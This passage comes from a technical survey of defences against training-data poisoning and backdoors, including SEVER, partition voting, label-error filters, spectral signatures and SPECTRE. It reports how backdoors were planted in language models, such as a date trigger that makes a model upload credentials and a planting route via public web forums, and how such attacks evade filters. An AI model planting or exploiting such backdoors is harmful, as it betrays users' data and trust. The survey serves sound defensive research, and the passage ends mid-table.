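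Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs. Their backdoor made a model upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. No run with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when almost half the data was poisoned. They conclude that installing the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share of the data, though they varied the number of clean examples only fourfold. The clean examples affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. With at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when there were fewer clean examples than poisoned ones.

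However, a purely numerical rule cannot be right in general. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when the user's name is Michael. With 30,000 training examples in total, the backdoor worked best when 30% were poisoned, producing German in 58.7% of responses, and didn't work at all when every example was poisoned. Adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones made the attack stronger, even though this lowers $\varepsilon$ and so improves SEVER's bound.

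The table shows how little the bound has to do with whether a backdoor works.

| Experiment | Poisoned share | Bound on clean gradient | Did the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters, 250 documents | 0.00016% | $0.01\sigma$ | yes |
| Souly and colleagues, 600 million parameters, 250 documents | 0.0035% | $0.046\sigma$ | yes |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 0.1% | $0.25\sigma$ | yes, on 92.7% of requests within 32 attempts |
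| Pallakonda and colleagues, just under 750 poisoned examples | almost 50% | none | no |

An attacker must also get the poisoned data into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text survives web crawling and data curation. They concluded that posting through public discussion interfaces on other people's websites is a feasible way to plant it.

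### Could the filter remove backdoor examples anyway?

The guarantee could stop backdoors and targeted poisoning, but the theorem doesn't ensure this. Backdoor examples share a trigger and a target label, so their gradients probably have a common direction until the network has learned the backdoor. A similar spectral filter, applied to a network's internal representations, has detected backdoor examples in practice. Some targeted attacks might be even easier to detect. Goldblum and colleagues describe one, Witches' Brew, that aligns the gradients of the poisoned images with the gradient that would make the model misclassify the target.

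But SEVER misses any poisoned examples, like the forged flats, that the network has fitted by the end of training. The gibberish documents are probably an exception, since no model can predict random tokens.

A very small share of poisoned data is also hard to detect. To exceed SEVER's threshold of $12\sigma^2$ on their own, the poisoned gradients must lie about $\sigma\sqrt{12/\varepsilon}$ from the mean in one direction. That distance is $35\sigma$ at 1% corruption and about $2{,}700\sigma$ for 250 documents in the largest model's training data. If the gradients have an effective rank of 1,000, clean ones typically lie about $32\sigma$ from the mean, so the poisoned ones would have to be about 86 times as far away.

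The filter has a better chance in fine-tuning. In the runs of Pallakonda and colleagues, 750 poisoned examples made up at least 19% of the data, and at that share a distance of $8\sigma$ is enough. But that share is far above the 3% that SEVER's proof covers, so whether the filter works would depend on the particular attack.

### Voting over models trained on separate data

A different kind of guarantee does apply to deep networks. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate network on each and has the networks vote on every new input. A hash function assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding or deleting one example changes only one part and at most one vote.

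If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the prediction stays the same after any

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or deletions, or one fewer in some cases because of how the method breaks ties. Replacing an example counts as two changes. For example, if 180 of 250 networks vote for "cat" and 40 for "dog", no adversary who made fewer than 70 changes can have affected the answer. The training procedure must be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seeds.

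This certificate requires no assumption about gradients, convexity or the distribution of the clean data. It also covers individual inputs, as a defence against targeted poisoning must. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, explain that it protects against backdoors too, if the trigger would not fool networks trained on clean data. However, the certificate guarantees only that the poisoning did not change the answer, which may still be wrong.

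The number of changes that can be certified is often small. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or deleted training images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. Certifying more changes requires more networks, each trained on less data.

Training need not take longer, because each network is trained on only part of the data and can be smaller. On a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, Wang and Feizi trained 16 narrow networks in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. But classifying the 50,000 validation images took six to eight times as long. Even a unanimous vote of 16 networks certifies a prediction against at most eight changes to a training set of 1.28 million images.

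*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later obtained larger certificates from the same idea by using each example to train several networks, in a carefully arranged pattern. There may not be much more to gain this way. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting over partitions with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

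Text is harder to certify than a single label because each token depends on the earlier ones and many different answers are acceptable. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore also certifies that an adversary cannot produce a *particular* harmful output. Suppose 50 of 100 models vote for one harmless word, 45 for another and 5 for a harmful one. Changing three votes could switch the answer from one harmless word to the other, but making the harmful word win would take at least 29 changes.

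With this method, Ghitu and Wicker certified some tool calls by AI agents against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. Generating text with many models is slow, which they call an open problem. The certificate also covers only the data that the method divides up, so if all the models start from the same pretrained network, a backdoor from pretraining can affect every vote.

Certifying a language model against the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues would require a lead of about 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. Dividing the largest model's 260 billion tokens among them would leave 520 million each, enough for a model with only 26 million parameters at the same ratio of data to size. In practice, ten models might be enough. The attack failed with 100 documents in the experiments, and no matter how the adversary distributes 250 documents over ten parts, at most two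 parts can receive more than 100. The other eight models would probably outvote those two. Ghitu and Wicker found that voting reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, well beyond what they could certify.

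## Can corrupted labels be filtered without computing full gradients?

If an adversary can change only the labels, a filter can use the network's outputs alone, without any per-example gradients. Liu and colleagues based their 2021 method on this idea, aiming to bring an agnostic guarantee to deep networks. The method increases training time by only about half and did well in their tests. Its error bound is of order $\varepsilon$, but this is less of an improvement over SEVER's $\sqrt\varepsilon$ than it seems.

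### Dropping the examples with the largest errors

By the chain rule, the gradient of example $i$ is

$$\nabla f_i(w) = J_i^\top a_i .$$

Here $a_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's $q$ outputs, and the Jacobian $J_i$ is the $q \times d$ matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the parameters. $J_i$ depends on the input but not on the label, so a wrong label changes only $a_i$. For squared loss and cross-entropy, $a_i$ is the prediction minus the label, up to a constant factor. In a ten-class problem, it has ten entries regardless of the network's size.

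Each step of training then works as follows.

1. Draw a random mini-batch and compute the network's predictions.
2. Compute the length of $a_i$ for each example.
3. Drop the fraction $\tau$ of the batch with the largest lengths.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the rest.

The method raises $\tau$ gradually to $\varepsilon$ over the first few epochs. Unlike in SEVER, an example dropped at one step can return later.

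In the table of ten flats, changing the price of the most expensive flat from 11 to 0 lowered the fitted slope from 2 to 1.5. Suppose we train from $w = 0$ on the whole table and drop the row with the largest error at each step. At first the filter drops a correct row, because the forged price of zero matches the prediction. Once the slope passes 1, the forged row has the largest error and the filter drops it from then on, so training ends at a slope of 1.94.

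The filter would fail if the adversary could also forge inputs. Suppose the adversary replaces the same flat with one of size 100 at a price of 150. With small steps, training again starts by moving the slope towards 1.94. But near a slope of 1.5 the forged row has almost no error, so the filter keeps it, and its huge size holds the slope at 1.50.

### Where the bound comes from

Liu and colleagues first prove a lemma about any rule that keeps a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of a batch. Suppose that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch has corrupted labels, and that no $J_i$ stretches a vector by more than a factor $C$. Let $k$ be the largest length of $a_i$ among the clean examples, and $v$ the largest among the corrupted examples that the rule keeps. Then the average gradient of the kept examples differs from that of the original clean batch by at most

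$$Ck\,\frac{3\varepsilon - 4\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon} + Cv\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The first term covers the clean gradients that are missing or have the wrong weight. The second covers the corrupted gradients that remain, and only this term depends on what the adversary does.

Dropping the largest $a_i$ ensures that $v \le k$. If a corrupted example with a length above $k$ survived, every dropped example would be at least as long and therefore corrupted too. More than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch would then be corrupted, which contradicts the assumption. Substituting $v = k$ gives the paper's Theorem 2, which bounds the error by $4\varepsilon Ck$. Since $k$ is the length of a vector with $q$ entries, Liu and colleagues write this bound as $O(\varepsilon\sqrt q)$.

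A standard result on gradient descent with biased gradients turns this into a bound on training. If the loss is smooth and training runs long enough, the clean gradient at some step has an expected length of order $\varepsilon\sqrt q$. That step may not be the last, and it can't be identified from the corrupted data.

The argument also works only if the corruption limit holds in every batch, which it won't if the batches are random. With 10% corruption and batches of 128, the number of corrupted examples averages 12.8 with a standard deviation of 3.4, so a filter that drops a tenth of each batch will drop too few in about half the batches. Dropping a sixth would reduce this to about one batch in a hundred.

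### Is it better than SEVER's bound?

Liu and colleagues' assumption on $C$ is quite different from SEVER's assumption on $\sigma$, though they describe the two as similar, since both limit a largest singular value. $\sigma$ limits how much the clean gradients vary across the dataset in any one direction, whereas $C$ limits the Jacobian of every example. Together, $C$ and $k$ cap the length of every clean gradient at $Ck$.

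Liu and colleagues note that a uniform cap on the clean gradients would remove the factor $\sqrt d$ from the error of their simpler rule, which drops the longest full gradients, but they call this assumption "too strong". Yet their theorem for corrupted labels relies on such a cap. With it, dropping the longest full gradients also has an error of order $\varepsilon$, even when the inputs are corrupted. So the improvement from $\sqrt\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ comes from the cap, while restricting the corruption to labels makes the filtering faster.

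The bound can still depend on the number of parameters through the cap $C$. In a linear model with one output, $J_i$ is just the input. If the input has $d$ features of typical size 1, its length is about $\sqrt d$, so $C$ is at least $\sqrt d$ and the bound is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. In a deep network, the derivative of an output with respect to a last-layer weight is the activation of a hidden unit. With $h$ hidden units whose activations are around 1, these derivatives alone give $J_i$ a length of at least about $\sqrt h$, so $C$ grows as the network gets wider.

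SEVER's $\sigma$ may also grow with the width, so the fair comparison is between $Ck$ and $\sigma$. If the clean gradients have effective rank $r$, their typical length is at least $\sigma\sqrt r$, and the cap must be at least this large. Ignoring constants, the bound of Liu and colleagues is then at least $\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt r$, while SEVER's is $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. Their bound can be smaller than SEVER's only if $r$ is below $1/\varepsilon$.

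| Effective rank | Liu and colleagues, at best | SEVER |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $0.055\sigma$ | $0.1\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $0.32\sigma$ | $0.1\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 (isotropic) | $10\sigma$ | $0.1\sigma$ |

The table assumes 1% corruption. The gradients of trained networks vary mostly in a few directions, so the first row may well be realistic for some networks. But the bound uses the longest clean gradient, which can be much longer than a typical one.

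### For class labels, the bound is no better than without a filter

With cross-entropy, changing the label from one class to another changes $a_i$ by a vector of length exactly $\sqrt2$, whatever the network predicts. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the average gradient therefore moves by at most

$$\sqrt2\,\varepsilon C \approx 1.41\,\varepsilon C$$

*without any filter*. This is already a bound of order $\varepsilon$, and it doesn't depend on the number of classes.

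The filter's bound, $4\varepsilon Ck$, is smaller than the bound for ordinary training only if $k$ is below 0.35. Liu and colleagues argue that $k$ is small in deep networks because they can fit nearly everything. However, $k$ is the maximum length of $a_i$ over the clean examples in the batch, and this length is at least 0.71 for any example the network misclassifies. A single misclassified clean example therefore makes the filter's bound at least twice as large as the bound for ordinary training.

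The filter may still be useful for classification, because both numbers are upper limits and the true errors may be much smaller. But the theorem can't explain why filtering would help there. It is more informative for regression, where an adversary can set a target to any number, so without a filter a single example could move the average gradient by any amount.

### Results for regression

Liu and colleagues tested the regression version on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The task was to predict the positions of the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth from 512 features computed by another network. They corrupted between 10% and 40% of the training targets in five ways. The table shows the $R^2$ on clean test data for two of these types of corruption. An $R^2$ of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and a negative value means they are worse than always predicting the average.

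| Method | Wrong linear function, 10% | Wrong linear function, 40% | Random values, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −2.33 | −32.22 | 0.656 |
| Clipping each example's gradient | 0.68 | −1.60 | 0.821 |
| Huber loss | 0.868 | −2.53 | 0.825 |
| Dropping the largest $a_i$ | 0.876 | 0.847 | 0.878 |
| Dropping the longest full gradients | 0.876 | 0.857 | 0.876 |

In the first two columns, the corrupted targets all follow the same wrong linear function of the features, so their errors push the model in the same direction. The filter's advantage is very large in this case. When the wrong targets are random, even ordinary training does fairly well.

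The last row is surprising because dropping the longest full gradients did just as well, despite its poor guarantee of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Liu and colleagues suggest that the gradients in this task may have been short anyway. The experiment doesn't show any practical benefit from the better bound.

*Robust Learning of Deep Neural Networks under Data Corruption* (Liu, 2022), a dissertation by the first author of the 2021 paper, also tests the filter on measurements from about 10,000 lakes. When a quarter of the phosphorus values in the training data were set to the maximum, ordinary training had an $R^2$ of −23.55 and the filter had 0.35. When a quarter of the nitrogen values followed a wrong linear function, the filter's $R^2$ was only 0.05, though ordinary training was again below zero.

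### Trimmed loss and co-teaching

For squared loss, the length of $a_i$ increases with the loss, so the filter drops the examples with the largest losses. This rule was already known as self-paced learning or trimmed loss. Shen and Sanghavi's 2019 version alternates between selecting the low-loss examples and training on them. The regression results above therefore also apply to trimmed loss.

For cross-entropy, the two rules can rank examples differently. The loss depends only on the probability of the labelled class, but the length of $a_i$ also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Liu gives an example with ten classes. One prediction gives the labelled class 0.28 and every other class 0.08, while another gives the labelled class 0.30 and one other class 0.34. The first has the higher loss (1.27 against 1.20), but the second has the longer $a_i$ (0.80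 against 0.76). The second label is more suspicious, because the network gives one particular alternative more probability than the labelled class.

The difference is limited because, with ten classes, the length of $a_i$ can vary by at most 34% for a given loss. In the experiments, this difference mattered mainly when the wrong labels followed a pattern.

Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks the examples with small losses, and the other network trains on them. The two networks start from different weights and tend to make different mistakes, so each is less likely to reinforce its own wrong choices. Co-teaching has no robustness guarantee and roughly doubles the computation. Liu and colleagues also tested a combination, in which two networks exchange the examples with the shortest $a_i$.

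They trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. "Random" means the wrong label could be any other class, and "paired" means each class had one fixed wrong label, such as "dog" for "cat". The table shows percentage accuracy on clean test images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50% random | CIFAR-10, 45% paired | CIFAR-100, 50% random | CIFAR-100, 45% paired |
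|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.6 | 48.1 | 20.5 | 27.7 |
| Trimmed loss | 72.2 | 59.0 | 37.9 | 27.6 |
| Dropping the largest $a_i$ | 74.2 | 71.4 | 38.4 | 33.3 |
| Co-teaching | 74.3 | 72.4 | 38.8 | 29.7 |
| Co-teaching with $a_i$ | 75.4 | 73.8 | 40.6 | 34.4 |

Trimmed loss does nearly as well as the new filter when the wrong labels are random, but much worse when they are paired. This is probably because, with paired labels, the network puts most of the remaining probability on one other class, and only $a_i$ reflects this.

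These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were small and the comparison includes no methods after 2020. The corruption was also much simpler than the theory allows. Liu and colleagues say it is hard to design experiments for agnostic corruption, and none of their wrong labels were designed to defeat the filter.

The filter needs an estimate of the corruption rate $\varepsilon$. With 45% paired labels on CIFAR-10, the combined method reached 73.8% accuracy with the correct rate, 65.1% with a rate ten points too low and 79.4% with a rate ten points too high. Overestimating by ten points improved accuracy in five of the six settings tested. The exception was CIFAR-10 with 70% random labels, where the filter was dropping 80% of every batch. Overestimating probably helps because, with the correct rate, about half the batches contain more wrong labels than the filter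 removes.

A filter of this kind must act before the network memorises the wrong labels. This one reaches full strength within a few epochs, so it should usually act in time.

### Choosing typical examples instead of dropping unusual ones

Baharan Mirzasoleiman and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2020. Their method looks for a coreset, a small weighted subset of the data that can stand in for the rest. Within each class, it selects the examples at the centre of groups with similar gradients, using last-layer gradients because they take less computation than full gradients. It assumes that clean examples of a class resemble each other, while wrongly labelled ones are scattered.

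This assumption is reasonable for random errors, but a coordinated attack can violate it. If an adversary gives the same wrong label to many similar images, their gradients form a separate group, and the method may select that group's central example as typical. Early stopping has the same weakness when an adversary corrupts a whole cluster.

### Clipping long gradients

Per-example clipping keeps every example but shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $c$ to length $c$. Replacing a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples can then move the average by at most $2\varepsilon c$, even if the adversary forges inputs. Clipping requires a good choice of $c$ but no estimate of $\varepsilon$.

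If clean gradients have standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ directions, their length is about $\sigma\sqrt d$. The clipping threshold $c$ must be at least this large to leave them intact, so the error is of order $\varepsilon\sigma\sqrt d$. For a million parameters and 1% corruption, the error is $10\sigma$, a hundred times SEVER's $0.1\sigma$.

Lowering the limit doesn't help, because it shrinks the clean gradients as well. If $c$ is a tenth of the clean gradients' usual length, bad and clean gradients each have a tenth of the effect, so the adversary can still hold the model at a point where the clean average gradient is about $10\sigma$. As with the cap on clean gradients, this improves if the effective rank is low.

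In the CelebA tests, per-example clipping helped against random label errors but failed when a large share of the labels followed a wrong linear function. The Huber loss, which caps the size of $a_i$ in regression and so clips at the output, showed the same pattern. Clipping only the average gradient of each batch, as many developers do to keep training stable, made almost no difference. It shortens the step but doesn't change its direction, so the corrupted examples have as much influence on the direction as before, relative to the clean ones.

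### Extending the filter to backdoors

A typical backdoor example has a wrong label and a small trigger in its input. Liu therefore combined a filter for wrong labels with adversarial training, which teaches a network to ignore small changes to its inputs. Each training step first uses only the examples that pass the filter to search for one small perturbation that raises the loss as much as possible when added to every image in the batch. It then adds this perturbation to the images, filters again and updates the network.

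If the trigger has size at most $\rho$ and the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the input, the loss on triggered inputs exceeds the training loss on perturbed inputs with correct labels by at most

$$L(2\rho + \varepsilon\rho)$$

plus a sampling term. The filter's job is to keep this training loss low although some labels are wrong. The analysis assumes that less than half of each class is corrupted. For a deep network, $L$ may be large, so the bound is useful mainly as a reason for combining the two methods.

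Liu tested the combination on CIFAR-10 with two triggers, a small checkerboard in the corner and a faint noise pattern over the whole image. The table shows the percentage of triggered test images that the network still classified *correctly*.

| Trigger and share of poisoned data | Ordinary training | Filter alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 15% | 2.1 | 81.7 | 66.6 | 80.2 |
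| Checkerboard, 45% | 1.9 | 17.5 | 51.3 | 58.9 |
| Noise, 15% | 2.3 | 6.4 | 65.2 | 79.7 |
| Noise, 45% | 1.9 | 8.1 | 34.7 | 49.9 |

The filter alone stopped the checkerboard pattern at 15% poisoning but not the noise pattern, probably because the network learned the noise pattern so quickly that the poisoned examples soon had small errors and passed the filter. Adding adversarial training solved most of this problem but lowered accuracy on clean images. With 15% noise-triggered data, that accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 85.3% for ordinary training. At 45%, it was 57.2%, compared with 84.1%.

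These shares are far above the 0.00016% that was enough to plant a simple backdoor in a large language model. At that lower share, a filter that drops the expected number of bad examples would drop nothing from nearly every batch.

### A backdoor made only of wrong labels

An attacker can corrupt a network by changing only the training labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied one such attack, FLIP, which changes 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10. A network trained on these data classified 99.7% of triggered images from the chosen class as the attacker's target class. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.6% to 89.5%.

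FLIP first trains networks on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data and records how their parameters change. It then searches for labels on the clean images that would make a new network's parameters change in the same way, and flips the labels where the search most strongly favours another class. This attack fits Liu and colleagues' definition of corrupted supervision. They thought wrong labels were unlikely to change the gradient's direction systematically, because a label only rescales the gradient when there is a single output. That may be true of accidental errors, but an attacker can choose which labels to change so that their effects add up.

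The bound on the gradient doesn't rule out this attack. With 3% wrong labels, the average gradient moves by at most $0.042\,C$ at each step even without a filter, but the backdoor still works.

Many defences look for wrong labels using a network trained on those same labels. Dey and Islam also tested whether this matters. They compared each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours and measured how well this separated flipped labels from correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For an attack that relabelled dogs as cats, the score was 0.546 with features from the poisoned network and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the labels. Features from a network trained on the correct labels gave 0.995, so the problem was the corrupted labels and not supervised training in general.

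The filter of Liu and colleagues also relies on a network that is being trained on the labels it checks, although it starts before the network has fitted them. Checking labels against a separate pretrained model also takes little compute, since it needs only one pass through the data and no gradients. When Dey and Islam compared each image with the average DINOv2 features of every class, deleting 6% of the data removed the backdoor for one pair of classes. On three harder pairs, about a quarter of the attack's effect remained, and an attacker who knew the defence could get around it.

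They judged each defence by retraining the network on the data it kept, and found that better detection did not always give a safer model. Confident Learning, which compares labels with a model's predicted probabilities, had better detection scores than their own method on two of the four pairs. But it left the dog-to-cat attack 2.6 times as successful as their method did. Liu and colleagues had likewise argued that a filter should limit the combined effect of the corrupted examples, whether or not it identifies each one. FLIP suggests that the effect on the average clean gradient is the wrong one to limit for stopping a backdoor.

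## Can the filter run on compressed gradients or internal representations?

SEVER's filter needs a vector for each example. Instead of the full gradient, this could be the activations of one of the network's internal layers or a random compression of the gradient. At 4,096 numbers per vector, the vectors for 60,000 examples take about 1 GB, compared with 240 GB for the full gradients of a network with a million parameters.

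### Spectral signatures

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry applied SEVER's outlier score to activations to find backdoor examples. Jerry Li also co-wrote the SEVER paper.

1. Train the network on all the data.
2. For each class, collect the activations of a late layer for every example with that label, and subtract their average.
3. Find the top singular vector of these centred activations, and score each example by its squared projection onto it.
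4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones.
5. Retrain from scratch on the rest.

Activations have a big advantage over gradients. In a classifier's final layer, the gradient of example $i$ is

$$\big(p(x_i) - e_{y_i}\big)\,h_i^\top,$$

where $h_i$ is the vector of activations entering the layer and the first factor is the prediction error. The error vanishes once the network has fitted a poisoned example, but $h_i$ doesn't. Training also tends to amplify the trigger inside the network, because the trigger is a strong clue to the label. Tran and colleagues could not detect the poisoned examples from the raw images. They also tried robust optimisation methods, citing SEVER among others, and found that these did not detect the poisoned examples reliably. Vanishing gradients may be the reason, though they don't give details.

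They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small trigger to one class. In the eight main pairs of classes, the backdoor worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered test images before filtering. The filter left at most 57 poisoned images in the data, and often none. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate was within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method still worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class, which made the clean activations more varied.

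The theory behind the method concerns detection. Tran and colleagues call two groups $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable if there is a cutoff along the top direction with less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples beyond it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples within it. They prove that this holds if each group has variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction and the two means satisfy

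$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

At 5% poisoning, the condition requires the means to be about $11\sigma$ apart, which is sufficient but not necessary for the filter to work. The researchers' measurements for 500 triggered planes labelled as birds imply a distance of about 68 between the means, while the condition requires about 137. Yet the filter missed only seven of the 500 in what appears to be the same experiment.

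Even when the condition holds, it doesn't guarantee that the retrained network is safe, because a few poisoned examples may remain and the result doesn't cover how the network learns from them. A user also can't check the condition without knowing which examples are poisoned.

### When the top direction is the wrong one

The activations may vary most in a direction that has nothing to do with the attack. This can happen in the table of flats with a code word, where two forged listings for a flat of size 5 replaced the two flats of size 1. The model is linear and has no hidden layer, so we can use its inputs, the size $x$ and the code-word column $z$, as the representation.

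Size varies much more than the code word, so the top singular vector points almost entirely along $x$. The two flats of size 2 have the highest scores, about 3.3 each, while the forged rows score 1.8. Removing three rows, 1.5 times the number of forgeries, therefore removes both flats of size 2 and one forged row. The other forged row stays and is enough to keep the backdoor at full strength.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem by whitening the activations, which means rescaling them so that the clean ones have the same variance in every direction. In the table of flats, $z$ is always 0 in the clean rows, so even a small departure from 0 would stand out after whitening.

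SPECTRE replaces the scoring step of spectral signatures with four steps:

1. Reduce the activations of the suspect class from 4,096 dimensions to $k$, using the top $k$ singular vectors.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean activations with the robust estimator that Diakonikolas, Kamath and others published in 2017.
3. Use these estimates to centre and whiten all the activations.
4. Score each example with a version of quantum entropy scoring, and remove the top $1.5\varepsilon n$.

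If $h_i$ now stands for the whitened activations and $\Sigma$ for their covariance, the score is

$$\tau_i = \frac{h_i^\top Q\, h_i}{\operatorname{tr} Q}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\Sigma - I)}{\|\Sigma\| - 1}\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the squared length of $h_i$ divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the score gives more weight to directions with high variance, until only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$. In one test with 500 poisoned images, scoring by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, scoring by length left three, and $\alpha = 4$ left none. In another test, with 62 poisoned images, scoring by length left 22 and the other two scores left five each.

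They also tested an attack that divides the poisoned images into groups, each with its own trigger pixel, and combines all the pixels at test time. This spreads the poisoned activations over several directions. The table shows the percentage of triggered test images on which the backdoor worked.

| Poisoned images | Trigger pixels | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
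| 500 | 1 | 94.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 1 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 0.1 |
| 125 | 1 | 62.7 | 83.4 | 0.0 |
| 500 | 3 | 99.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| 125 | 3 | 61.6 | 34.8 | 0.0 |

Spectral signatures did much worse here with 250 images than in the original paper, which used other pairs of classes. In the third row, the filter made the backdoor stronger, which Hayase and colleagues attribute to the removal of clean images. However, removing 188 clean images would raise the poisoned share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5%, so part of the increase may be ordinary variation between training runs.

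SPECTRE depends on the robust covariance estimate. On the attack in the last row, without whitening, the filter found none of the 125 poisoned images. It found 37 after whitening with the ordinary covariance and 123 after whitening with the robust one. The ordinary covariance is calculated from all the images, including the poisoned ones, so whitening with it partly hides them.

However, each class has only 5,000 images, far too few for the estimator's guarantee to apply. The guarantee assumes that the clean data are Gaussian and requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples. This is almost 7 billion for 4,096 dimensions and 5% poisoning, and even 20 dimensions would need 160,000.

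This shortage also makes the choice of $k$ important. If $k$ is too small, the reduced data may leave out the direction of the attack, and if it is too large, the covariance estimate becomes unreliable. In the worst case among the attacks tested, a fixed $k$ of 20 removed no poisoned images and a fixed $k$ of 100 removed 4%. Hayase and colleagues instead try many values and pick the one with the highest average score after filtering. This removed 98% of the poisoned images on average and 87% in the worst case. The same rule can identify the class the attacker is targeting.

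A later paper, *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, does give a guarantee about the trained model. It considers many clients training a model together, and adds a second network trained from scratch on filtered data with early stopping. The paper proves that, in a simplified setting, this network does not learn the backdoor if the filter is SPECTRE. It presents this as the first theoretical justification of its kind.

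### Attacks that these filters miss

Both methods need the poisoned examples to look different from the clean ones inside the network. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes one way an attacker can try to prevent this. In its tests, 100 of the 800 images in a class were poisoned, and the researchers specified which class the defence should check. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images were poisoned. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples from the clean ones on a dataset of house numbers but failed to do so on CIFAR-10.

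*Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) discusses an attack that also adds triggered images with correct labels. These images make the poisoned activations harder to separate, and defences that rely on separation can fail when the poisoned share is low. The paper's defence uses ten trusted clean examples per class as a reference. That is a small requirement for image classification, but SEVER and SPECTRE don't need any trusted data.

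Dey and Islam's tests of a label-only backdoor exposed another weakness, which is that the activations come from a network trained on the corrupted data.

Researchers have also used spectral signatures on models that process code. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which the method detected simple triggers at a high rate. The paper applies the method to CodeT5, a language model for code, using 768 activations per example and several singular vectors instead of one. Code models clearly need such defences, since every attack tested in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reached a 100% success rate, even with 1% poisoned data.

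### Compressing gradients at random

The other option is to keep the gradients but shorten them. A random projection multiplies each gradient $g$, which has $d$ entries, by a random matrix to get a vector with only $k$ entries:

$$\phi = P^\top g.$$

Here $P$ is a $d \times k$ matrix whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. The projection roughly preserves the length of any fixed vector, with a typical error of about 1% for $k = 4{,}096$, regardless of $d$.

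Power iteration also avoids storing the gradient matrix, but it has to go through the data again for every multiplication. With a random projection, SEVER can compute each gradient once, compress it and discard the original. It can then run many rounds of filtering at the same parameters with very little extra computation, which would help against an adversary who spreads the bad gradients over a hundred directions. After retraining, SEVER has to compute the gradients again.

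The drawback is that compression makes the clean gradients look more spread out. Let $\Sigma$ be their covariance and $r$ their effective rank, so that their total variance is $r\sigma^2$. The variance of the compressed gradients along a unit vector $u$ is

$$(Pu)^\top \Sigma\, (Pu).$$

The entries of $Pu$ are independent and have variance $1/k$, so the expected value of this expression is the total variance divided by $k$, or $\sigma^2 r/k$. In effect, the projection squeezes the variance from $d$ directions into $k$. For the direction with the most variance, a standard result on Gaussian matrices limits the standard deviation to about

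$$\sigma\left(1 + \sqrt{r/k}\right).$$

A shift in the average gradient keeps its length, so the same attack now has to stand out against more clean variation. SEVER's threshold must rise from $12\sigma^2$ to $12\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{r/k})^2$, or the filter may start removing clean examples from uncorrupted data. In SEVER's proof, this changes only the term for bad examples that remain in the data, and the bound on the clean gradient becomes

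$$\left(\sqrt{11} + \sqrt{12}\,\big(1+\sqrt{r/k}\big) + 1\right)\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon.$$

The table gives the result for a million parameters and $k = 4{,}096$.

| Effective rank | Increase in clean standard deviation (upper limit) | Error bound |
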